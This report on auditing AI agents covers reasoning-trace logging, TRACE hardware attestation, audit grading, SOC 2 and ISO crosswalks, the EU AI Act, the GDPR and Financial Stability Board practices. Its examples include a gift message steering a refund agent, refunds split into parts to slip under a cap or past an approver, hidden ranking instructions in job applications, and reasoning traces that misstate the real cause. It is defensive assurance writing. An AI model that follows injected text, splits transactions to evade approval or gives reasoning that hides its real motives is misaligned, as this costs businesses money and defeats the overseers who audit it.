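
Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies can log this text, often called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to AIUC, three passages in the Financial Stability Board's consultation draft suggest doing so. The draft lists chain-of-thought logs as enhanced documentation for generative AI, refers to methods that trace an agent's full reasoning path, and describes monitoring that records the reasoning at each autonomous decision.

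AIUC objects that one of the draft's own annexes undermines it by stating that a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it actually used. A trace might read "the customer has returned the parcel, so a refund is due" when the gift message was the real cause. An auditor who accepted that explanation would look for a fault in the warehouse. AIUC adds that stored traces can expose private, legally privileged or proprietary information. It wants the Board to rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results, which others can verify.

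AIUC is right about what should count as proof, but traces are still worth keeping. Action records show what an agent did but rarely why. If the refund agent splits a $600 claim into four refunds of $150, the log looks the same whether the agent misread the order as four items or split the claim to avoid the approver. If the trace mentioned the approver, investigators would know where to look first. In the Hugging Face case, one agent's written reasoning showed that it considered the attack arguably unauthorised, which a list of commands would not have revealed.

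The disagreement is smaller than it looks because AIUC accepts that reasoning summaries "may usefully supplement" the other records if readers treat them as unverified. E015 also includes traces in its optional execution chain. The retailer could keep traces for a shorter time than the action records, let fewer people read them, and never accept one as proof that a refund was justified.

The auditor can then rerun the agent to test an explanation drawn from the trace. For the headphones, the auditor would give the recorded input to a test copy of the agent 20 times with the gift message and 20 times without it. If the agent requests a refund 14 times with the message and never without it, the message almost certainly caused the refund, whatever the trace contains. This test needs the exact input and the same versions of the model and prompt, which is a strong reason to record all three.

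### How TRACE uses hardware as a witness

Even with a well-kept log, the auditor has to trust the company that runs the agent, because that company could have recorded false entries from the start. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification, is meant to reduce this reliance. The security company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced on August 25 that it would host the specification.

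TRACE relies on hardware attestation, in which a processor vouches for the software it runs. For the refund agent, it could work as follows.

1. The retailer runs the agent's software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's administrator can't normally read or alter.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
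3. A verifier compares this hash with the one for the approved software. If an engineer has removed the refund cap from that software, the two differ.
4. The system produces a signed record that combines this result with the agent's identity, the model, the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools used.
5. A public register that allows additions but no deletions stores a reference to the record.

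The project page for *TRACE v0.1* shows a sample record for a payments agent. It contains a hash of the policy, a field showing that the system enforced that policy, the number of tool calls (three) and a hash of their transcript. An auditor can verify the record without contacting its issuer. But the record holds only the hash of the transcript, so the retailer must keep the transcript to show what the three calls were.

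OPAQUE makes a good case for this kind of evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes its argument that written policies and sandbox settings don't by themselves prove "which controls remained in force" during the Hugging Face incident. OPAQUE sells the protected computing that TRACE requires, so it gains if auditors expect these records.

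The proof covers what ran and under which rules. Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that it doesn't show that the agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. If the retailer's policy has no rule about returned parcels, the agent could refund the headphones and TRACE would still prove that the system faithfully enforced a bad policy. TRACE also doesn't protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use.

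The sample record includes a hash of the model's trained parameters. The retailer rents its model and doesn't have those parameters, so it would need the AI company's cooperation to fill in that field. The payment service probably runs outside the protected environment as well. TRACE could then show that the agent requested $190, but the auditor would need the payment service's records to confirm that the money moved.

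TRACE's developers label version 0.1 a preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show that companies produce these records for working agents or that any auditor has relied on them.

### Grading the evidence and the auditor

An auditor's conclusion depends on who could have altered the records and whether the auditor is likely to miss the same things as the agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. In the paper, "substrate" means the technical parts an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools and guardrails.

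| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what does the auditor's AI share with the agent? | Evidence: where do the records come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and guardrails | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
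| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component | Attested hardware, as in TRACE |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the retailer hires an outside firm, which scores 2. The firm uses an AI reviewer built on the same model as the refund agent, which scores 0 on substrate, and reads ordinary provider logs, which scores 1. The audit's overall grade is therefore 0. A gift message that fools the agent may well fool the reviewer too. A person who repeats a check by hand would score 3 on substrate for that check.

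The reasoning behind the substrate scale is statistical. If the agent and the reviewer each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two systems each miss 10% of faults, both will miss 1% of faults if their errors are independent. If their errors are perfectly correlated, both will miss 10%, so the second system adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both systems would miss 4.9% of faults. Buying a reviewer from another vendor therefore helps less than it would if the two systems' errors were independent.

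Ghanem and Al-Bander haven't tested the protocol on working agents. They calculated results for a hypothetical agent that checks invoices, using values they chose themselves. In these calculations, an internal audit that used provider logs and the same model family as the agent found and reported 5.9% of faults in two of four categories and none in the other two. An outside audit that used attested records and different technology found and reported at least 77.3% in every category. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that these aren't expected detection rates for any real system. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values.

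The calculations also show a weakness in using the lowest score as the overall grade. An internal team with different technology and attested records gets an overall grade of 1 but catches at least 51.6% of faults in every category, while an audit that scores 2 on all three scales catches only 45.8% in its worst category. A buyer should therefore ask for all three scores. To test the protocol properly, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in agents and measuring how many each kind of auditor finds.

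Their most useful point for the retailer, which doesn't depend on the model, is that a record can be impossible to alter and still be incomplete. They describe a register of web pages whose operator had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. A signed hash of half a page is evidence only about that half. They suggest that each important record include whether the software finished reading, what the record was drawn from and what it left out. If the retailer's log keeps only the first 500 characters of each order, and the gift message comes after them, even attested hardware will preserve an unaltered record that lacks the text that caused the refund.

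## How does one audit combine agent standards with SOC 2 and ISO certification?

A company can save work by collecting much of its evidence once and using it for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Each framework still leads to a separate conclusion, because each has its own requirements, scope and dates. A buyer who receives all four documents can easily assume, wrongly, that together they cover everything.

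SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to other businesses, so a retailer that sells only to shoppers has little use for it. Suppose the retailer offers to handle returns for 40 smaller shops, and its refund agent would pay out the shops' money. Before they sign, the shops want evidence that the agent is safe.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant compares a company's controls with the AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories. Nearly every report includes security, whose 33 "common criteria" cover areas such as access, changes and incidents. The company chooses which of the other four to add.

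| Category | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Security | A stranger can't send requests to the payment service |
| Availability | The returns service keeps working in the January rush |
| Processing integrity | The agent refunds the right amount, once, to the right card |
| Confidentiality | One shop can't see another's sales figures |
| Privacy | The retailer handles shoppers' addresses as its privacy notice promises |

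The choice matters for an agent that pays out money. In the headphones fraud, the $190 refund is largely a failure of processing integrity, because the agent used its own valid credentials. If the retailer chose only security, the auditor wouldn't have to check whether refunds are correct, and a clean report would contain little about the shops' main worry.

The criteria set no amounts. The accounting firm EY explains that SOC 2 controls are meant to meet a company's own service commitments and system requirements, and that companies won't all have the same controls. If the retailer promises in its contracts that a person approves every refund above $200, the auditor can test that specific requirement. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", a cap of $2,000 might be acceptable. A shop can get a more useful SOC 2 report next year by negotiating a more precise promise now.

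Each criterion has points of focus, which describe what a control that meets it usually includes. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself.

The report also contains management's description of the system, including its services, software, people, data and suppliers. For an agent, a useful description includes its model, tools and permissions. If the description mentions only an "AI-assisted returns platform", a shop can't tell whether the auditor checked the agent's credentials or just employees' passwords.

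### Type 1, Type 2 and the auditor's opinion

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. That period is three to twelve months, according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a vendor's guide.

Type 2 reports are much better evidence, but the auditor usually tests a sample. Suppose the retailer paid 1,200 refunds above $200 during the period, and 60 of them (5%) had no recorded approval. An auditor who checks 25 at random has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of picking none of the 60.

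Software should apply the same rule every time, so auditors often test an automated control such as a refund cap only once and then check that nobody changed it. The check for changes is essential because, if an engineer switched the cap off for one week in a 26-week period, a single test on a random day would have about a 4% chance of catching it. For refunds, the auditor can instead have a computer compare every payment with the cap and the approval records.

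The auditor's opinion takes one of four forms. An unqualified opinion is the good result, and a qualified one is good except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach an opinion. An auditor can give an unqualified opinion even when some tests fail. If three of the 25 sampled refunds lacked an approval, the auditor lists them as exceptions but may still decide that other controls, such as a daily review of large refunds, met the criterion. A shop that reads only the opinion would miss those exceptions.

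### How SOC 2 treats model providers and other suppliers

The refund agent relies on at least two outside companies, one that rents out the model and one that runs the payment service. In SOC 2, a supplier is a subservice organisation if the company needs the supplier's controls to keep its own promises. The report can use the inclusive method, which describes and tests the supplier's relevant controls, or the carve-out method, which leaves those controls out and lists what the company assumes the supplier does.

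The inclusive method is more informative, but it needs the supplier's cooperation. A large AI company is unlikely to open its systems to the auditor of every business that pays to use its model, so a buyer will probably get a report that uses the carve-out method.

Carving the payment service out of the audit could leave a gap in the most important control. The retailer's auditor can see that an employee entered a $200 refund limit in the settings, but the payment company's software determines whether a $201 refund is rejected, and the auditor's opinion doesn't cover that software. A shop would need the payment company's own report, or proof that the service rejected a $201 refund when someone tried one.

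Getting another report helps less with the model provider. The provider's SOC 2 report may show who can read shoppers' messages and how long the provider keeps them, but it won't show whether a gift message can steer the retailer's agent. AIUC-1's technical tests partly fill this gap because the testers attack the whole agent, including the rented model.

The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. For example, the retailer may assume that each shop will notify it of changes to its returns policy. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 without telling the retailer, the agent will keep paying for late returns, and the shop cannot use the retailer's clean report as a defence.

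### The proposed changes to SOC 2

The AICPA's revision of the trust services criteria is still a draft, and Umesh reports that the comment period runs until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Most buyers therefore won't see a report based on them before 2028.

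The additions on AI are points of focus, so unless the AICPA also changes how points of focus work, a company could leave one out and still meet the criterion. Besides prompt manipulation and model monitoring, the additions cover AI governance, data poisoning (planting false or harmful data that a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and the risks of automated decisions. Umesh doesn't list tool calls or transaction limits among them.

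The AICPA's previous update took a similar approach. EY (2022) reported that that update changed the points of focus and the guidance but not the criteria. The current draft goes further by combining, removing and adding criteria.

The AICPA has also proposed changes to two related documents. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a November proposal on how companies describe their systems. This proposal could matter more for agents than the list of AI risks, because a control on an agent is hard to test if the description omits the agent. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) covers drafts of the underlying attestation standards, which strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board had not issued a final version by August 22.

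Until these changes take effect, an ordinary SOC 2 report may contain nothing about prompt injection. Zeltser writes that SOC 2's scope doesn't include the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets. This is about right for attacks through text but too strong for permissions, because SOC 2's existing access criteria apply to an agent's credentials as much as to an employee's.

### What ISO/IEC 27001 adds

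ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a statement of applicability and leads to a three-year certificate. Its 2022 edition has 93 reference controls, including several on access rights, logs and suppliers.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can list each test and exception, while an ISO certificate mainly identifies the organisation, the scope and the dates. A shop that wants to know whether the retailer applied the access controls to its agent therefore has to ask for the statement of applicability and probably the internal audit report.

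### One permission limit in four frameworks

One control at the retailer limits the refund agent to two tools and has the payment service reject any refund that goes to a different card, exceeds the price paid, or exceeds $200 without an approval code. A crosswalk for this control might look as follows.

| Framework | Closest requirement | What it requires | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | CC6.3 | Access that reflects roles and responsibilities, with attention to least privilege and separation of duties | Well for the two tools, less well for amounts |
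| ISO/IEC 27001 | 5.15, 5.18 and 8.3 | Rules for access, regular review of access rights, and restricted access to information | Well for the order database, less well for amounts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.9.4 | Use of the AI system in line with its intended purpose | Loosely; the retailer has to define the purpose and the limit |
| AIUC-1 | D003 | Authorised and validated tool calls, limits on their rate and value, and a log | Closely |

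The processing integrity criteria on accurate and authorised processing fit the $200 amount better than CC6.3 does. This gives the shops another reason to ask the retailer to add that category to its SOC 2 report.

The same evidence can serve all four frameworks:

- the written rule, with its owner and the reason for choosing $200;
- a dated export of the agent's permissions and the payment service's settings;
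- the history of changes to both, with the name of whoever approved each one;
- the full list of refunds and refused requests, matched to the approval records.

The SOC 2 auditor needs this material for the whole audit period, so a screenshot from the day of the AIUC-1 audit would be of little use. The ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks that the rule follows from the retailer's risk assessment and that somebody reviews the access. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor compares the limit with the agent's intended use, and the AIUC-1 auditor compares it with the three core controls in D003. The retailer should therefore collect evidence that meets the strictest requirements, covering the full period for SOC 2 and every tool call for AIUC-1.

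Of the four, only AIUC-1 also requires an outsider to try to get around the limit through the agent, under D004. A SOC 2 auditor may well test the limit by sending a $201 refund straight to the payment service, but that bypasses the model. A D004 tester could ask the agent to refund a $450 television in three parts of $150. Each part is below $200, the total doesn't exceed the price, and the money goes to the original card, so every check passes, no person sees the request, and nothing looks wrong in the settings or change history.

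The result of this test can also support the ISO/IEC 42001 control on verification and validation, and it gives the SOC 2 auditor a reason to ask whether the cap should apply to each order instead of each refund.

One audit firm can handle much of this work. Schellman provides SOC reports, ISO certificates and AIUC-1 audits. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced on November 4 that its provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 had become full accreditation. Sensiba says companies with ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1 because some controls overlap, particularly in governance and data security. The claim is credible partly because it is limited, since neither of those areas includes attack tests or checks on tool calls.

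### The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they were combining their work. The two organisations call the resulting certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes it as an "assurance certification" in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The accounting firm EisnerAmper, whose partners helped develop it, calls it "SOC 2 + AIUC-1 Certification" in a headline carried by Targeted News Service.

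These names combine an accountant's opinion with a certificate, so a customer can't tell from them whether they will get one opinion on everything or two documents from one project.

A single opinion would follow the model of the SOC 2+ report, in which an accountant adds outside criteria to a SOC 2 examination and signs one opinion on both sets. This is harder with AIUC-1 because AIUC runs the technical tests under the existing scheme. An accountant may use a specialist's work but has to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, and remains responsible for the opinion. That evaluation would be awkward if the specialist had also written the standard and helped to design the offering.

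Issuing two documents would be simpler. The accounting firm would sign the SOC 2 report, AIUC would issue its certificate, and the retailer would answer most questions only once. But the shops would have to check that both documents cover the same agent and overlapping dates.

A single opinion would be more useful to the shops, provided it covers the attack tests. If the accountant's opinion covers only the ordinary controls and the AIUC-1 results are in an unaudited appendix, the combined report provides no more assurance than two separate documents, although it appears to. Recipients of a pilot report can check whether the opinion paragraph mentions the tests.

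### Where a combined audit fails

Mismatched scopes are the most common source of trouble, because each framework covers something different. The retailer's SOC 2 report might cover the returns service, its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate the head office's computer systems, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the data science department, and its AIUC-1 certificate the refund agent. Customer service runs the agent, so it may fall outside both ISO certificates. KPMG describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as the firm's, but its AIUC-1 certificate covers only aIQ Capture. A client who uses a different KPMG agent can therefore rely only on the ISO certification.

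Dates cause a less visible problem. Suppose a shop reads the retailer's documents in December 2026, all of them current:

| Document | What it covers | Model at the time | Refund cap at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Last audit in March | Old | $200 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Last audit in May | Old | $200 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | January to June | Old | $200 |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Last tests in September | New | $200 |
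| The agent in use | December | New | $500 |

The retailer replaced the model in August and raised the cap in October, so no auditor or tester has examined the agent that the shop would use. Companies often cover the months after a SOC 2 period with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor checks this letter, but it is still worth requesting because a manager who has to sign it may remember the new cap.

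The retailer could reduce the problem by planning the SOC 2 period and the AIUC-1 test dates together. If the SOC 2 period ran from July to December and the AIUC-1 tests took place in September and December, the SOC 2 auditor would see both changes in the records, and the December tests would cover the new cap.

A supplier can also be missing from all four documents. Suppose an outside company stores the agent's conversations for the retailer. The SOC 2 report carves that company out of its scope, and both ISO auditors see only that the retailer sent it a questionnaire. AIUC-1's testers attack through the agent, which can't reach the stored conversations. If a thief then copies 36,000 conversations with names and addresses, all four documents may still have been correct. To avoid this gap, somebody has to list every company that receives the agent's data and which report covers it.

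Crosswalks cause a different kind of error when readers assume that matching headings mean equivalent requirements. All four frameworks cover logs, for instance. A record of who logged in to each server might satisfy the ISO/IEC 27001 control, but it wouldn't explain why the agent paid for the headphones. The same words can also mean different things. In ISO/IEC 42001, "third-party" relationships are mainly those with suppliers, while in AIUC-1's "Third-party testing of tool calls" the third party is an independent tester. Software that builds a crosswalk by matching words could easily pair the two.

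A match may also hold in only one direction. Evidence for D003 helps show that the agent has suitable access, which is part of CC6.3. But CC6.3 also covers employees, so the D003 evidence can't satisfy it alone. A careful crosswalk would mark each row as equal, broader, narrower or partly overlapping, and state what evidence is missing.

Without those labels, a total can be misleading. If a software vendor advertises that a company's existing evidence covers 80% of AIUC-1, or about 41 of the 51 requirements, the remaining ten could include all six that call for quarterly tests. Those tests are the main reason to get an AIUC-1 certificate.

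### Fieldguide and the STAR registry

Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that its Field Agents had earned AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. An accounting firm that wants to use these agents on its clients' files has good reason to ask Fieldguide for three documents:

- The AIUC-1 results bear on whether a sentence planted in a client's file could change what an agent does.
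- A SOC 2 Type 2 report would cover who at Fieldguide can open those files, and whether the access controls worked all year.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that an outsider had examined how Fieldguide assesses the risks of its AI, though not whether a given agent makes mistakes.

The documents can be used together only if the SOC 2 description and the ISO scope include the Field Agents. The accounting firm also has to check how it uses the agents. Fieldguide's certificates don't cover, for example, the firm's decision to connect an agent to its document store with an administrator's login.

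Fieldguide claims in its announcement that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in audit work. That claim is too strong for any certificate based on a limited set of tests. An accounting firm should be especially careful about relying on it, because an agent's mistake could end up in the firm's opinion on another organization's controls.

Buyers can also have trouble finding a provider's assurance documents. Nexurion notes that SOC 2 reports are private and that there is no public list of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry is public, and anyone can use it to look up a cloud or AI provider. Some entries contain only the provider's own answers to a questionnaire, while others rest on an outside audit, so a buyer has to check the entry's level to see which kind it is.

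STAR also shows that a combined audit can work. For cloud services, an accountant can examine a provider against the SOC 2 criteria and the alliance's own list of cloud controls in one engagement, and a certifier can do the same with ISO/IEC 27001 and that list. In each case, one auditor can examine both sets of controls. AIUC-1 is harder to add because its attack tests need different skills and must be repeated every quarter. According to KPMG, the alliance helped develop AIUC-1, but a STAR entry for AI doesn't show that anyone has run attack tests on the provider's agent.

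### In what order should a buyer read the reports?

A shop deciding whether to let the retailer's agent pay out its money could read the documents in this order.

1. **The scopes and dates of all four.** This takes a few minutes and may save hours. The shop looks for the refund agent by name, with its tools, and sets aside any document that doesn't cover it.
2. **The AIUC-1 test results.** The shop asks for the latest quarterly report and turns to forbidden tool calls. It checks how many different attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded in the first round, and what the retailer changed afterwards.
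3. **The SOC 2 opinion and exceptions.** The shop checks that the report is Type 2 and includes processing integrity. It then reads the tests on access, changes and approvals, including those in which the auditor found a problem.
4. **The suppliers and the shop's own duties.** These are also in the SOC 2 report. For each supplier that the auditor carved out, the shop asks for that company's report or decides to accept the gap.
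5. **The ISO certificates and statements of applicability.** The shop checks that the certifier is accredited and looks for excluded controls that matter to the agent.
6. **Changes since the last test.** The shop asks for a dated list of changes to the model, prompt, tools, permissions and limits.

The test results come before the SOC 2 report because the shop's largest risk is that someone tricks the agent into paying. A company buying an agent to summarise medical letters might reverse the two, since its main worry would be who can read the letters. The ISO certificates come late because they contain the least information about any one agent, though they matter more if the shop expects to use several of the retailer's agents over the years.

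Using the documents in the table above, the shop would not discover the $500 cap until step 6. It could then ask the retailer to restore the $200 cap for its orders until the next outside test, and put the limit into the contract so that next year's SOC 2 auditor has a promise to check.

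## What do laws and financial supervisors add, and can a certificate satisfy them?

Buyers can accept any certificate they like, but regulators decide for themselves what counts as evidence of compliance with the law. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties that depend on an agent's purpose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent handles personal data. Banks and insurers also answer to financial supervisors. Neither an AIUC-1 nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves compliance with these laws or supervisors' requirements, though both can be useful evidence.

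### How the AI Act classifies an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but the duties that apply to a system depend mainly on its intended purpose. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems and requires disclosure of the use of AI for some other systems. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

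Suppose the retailer sells in the EU and builds a second agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and suggests ten for interview. A recruiter approves every invitation, so this agent has less autonomy than the refund agent, which pays out money on its own. However, only the hiring agent is high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment but not refunds.

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as converting applications into a standard format. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that evaluates personal traits such as likely performance at work. Ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.

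The refund agent's main duty comes from Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026 and requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Other laws still apply. For example, EU shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and the retailer must repay them even if the agent's prompt contains a stricter policy.

A new task can change an agent's classification. If the refund agent starts deciding which shoppers may pay in instalments, it is assessing their creditworthiness, which makes it high-risk. If the retailer had bought the agent from a supplier as a customer-service tool, the retailer would become the system's provider under Article 25, with the same duties as a company that built it. The engineer who adds the instalment tool may not realise that this has happened.

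### The duties for a high-risk agent

Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or has someone develop it under its own name. The retailer built the hiring agent for itself, so it is both the provider and the user, which the Act calls the deployer. The table compares five of the provider's duties with AIUC-1.

| Article | Main duty | For the hiring agent | Closest part of AIUC-1 |
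|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test whether an application ranks lower under a different name | The list of risks (C001) and quarterly tests |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs that help to trace risks and monitor the system | Log each ranking with the versions of the model and prompt | Logs (E015) |
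| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The recruiter can reject a ranking or switch the agent off | Human approval (D003.4) and the ability to stop the agent (C009), both optional |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach suitable levels of all three, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Resist hidden text in an application that tells the model to rank it first | Attack tests (B001) |
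| 17. Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, tests, changes, incidents and legal compliance | Name who approves a new model | A quality management system (E013), optional |

Article 9 is stricter than AIUC-1 about tests because it requires metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. For example, the retailer might require that changing only the name on an application alters the shortlist in at most 1% of cases. To support that claim with 95% confidence, it would need to test about 300 independent pairs of applications and find no change in the shortlist. The Act doesn't set the limit, so a provider could still choose a lenient one, but it would have to defend its choice to the authorities.

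The Act also sets a minimum retention period, which AIUC-1 lacks. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the record should still exist if an unsuccessful applicant complains after four months.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's autonomy, risks and context. The people overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A recruiter who sees only ten names and an "approve" button has little chance of noticing that the agent ranks older applicants lower.

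Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text in an application reasonably fits that description, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 amendments moved their start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, the duties now start on August 2, 2028. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

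Article 43 of the Act lets the provider of a recruitment system carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the hiring agent doesn't need an outside audit. The retailer would check its own system, complete the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. AIUC-1 is stricter than the law on this point, because it requires outsiders to attack the agent every quarter.

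### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", are too broad to give engineers much guidance. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details. The European Commission requests them, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission then publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

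An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, and a standard on quality management gives no presumption about cybersecurity. The presumption comes from conforming to the standard, so a provider doesn't necessarily need a certificate to benefit. Companies may ignore harmonised standards, but then they have to show in some other way that they meet the law.

CEN and CENELEC have finished several AI standards by adopting international ones, including ISO/IEC 22989 on terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. Being a European standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standards written specifically for the Act have taken longer. The first to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286 on quality management ("pr" marks a draft), in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC were then aiming to have the main set ready by the end of 2026. No standard yet gave a presumption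 under the Act in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The delay in writing the standards was one of its main reasons. A buyer whose supplier claims the presumption should ask for the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001 also exists in a European edition, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act because the EU's Official Journal has not published a reference to it. Its content doesn't match the Act closely either, because Article 17 requires procedures for particular legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18286 to address Article 17's requirements.

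AIUC-1 is further from providing a presumption of conformity because a private company publishes it, and only the European standards bodies can write harmonised standards. A company can still reuse its AIUC-1 evidence. For example, a report on attacks against the hiring agent could go into the technical documentation to support compliance with Article 15.

Under Article 42 of the Act, a system with a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided the Official Journal lists the scheme and the certificate covers those requirements. Neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is such a scheme.

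### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR already applies to both of the retailer's agents, whatever their risk class. Article 5 limits personal data to what a purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. This is stricter than AIUC-1's limit on data access because the retailer has to justify each field. The retailer would struggle to explain why the agent needs a gift message to answer a question about a delivery date. Removing that field protects the person who wrote the message and blocks the headphones fraud.

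The same article restricts using data for new purposes. Customers who describe a medical problem to explain a return haven't given the retailer permission to use that information for advertising. Logs also need a time limit. The retailer could reasonably keep refund records for as long as customers can dispute the refunds, but the possibility of an audit is a poor reason to keep every conversation for ten years.

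An AI company that supplies a model to a retailer is a processor under the GDPR if it handles customers' data only on the retailer's instructions. Article 28 then requires a contract that covers security, confidentiality, audits and data deletion. The retailer remains responsible as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

If the refund agent gives one customer's address to another, that is a personal data breach. The retailer has to record it. It must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, for example because the customer whose address was disclosed is hiding from a violent former partner, the retailer must tell that customer as well. These decisions will be very hard to make in three days if the retailer's logs don't show which addresses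 the agent disclosed.

Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The hiring agent may fall under it even though a recruiter sends the invitations. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A ranking that a recruiter nearly always accepts looks similar. It is less clear whether refusing a $45 refund is significant enough, but the retailer can avoid much of the argument by letting a person review any refusal.

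Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an authority can approve a certification scheme for data processing, and a company can use the resulting certificate as part of its evidence of compliance. Under the same article, the certificate lasts at most three years and doesn't reduce the company's responsibility. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are not approved schemes of this kind. The retailer can still use their audit evidence to help show that it took suitable security measures, but not that it had a lawful reason to use the data.

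### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

Financial supervisors hold a bank responsible for its AI even when someone else built it. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report dated June 10, 2026, proposes 12 practices, from oversight by the board of directors to the management of suppliers. The law firm Linklaters notes that the report came amid concern about how advanced AI could affect cybersecurity, prompted partly by Anthropic's Mythos model. Banks can choose which practices to adopt, since the list is not an international standard, but they must still obey local law.

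The consultation report explains why agents need particular care. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. As agents multiply, people can't realistically watch every decision, and some actions may be impossible to undo. The Financial Stability Board therefore lists steps that institutions can take, including:

- giving each agent its own identifier;
- defining which actions are prohibited and which need human approval;
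- requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value;
- restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- keeping an audit trail of transactions, and watching for agents that open more records than their task requires.

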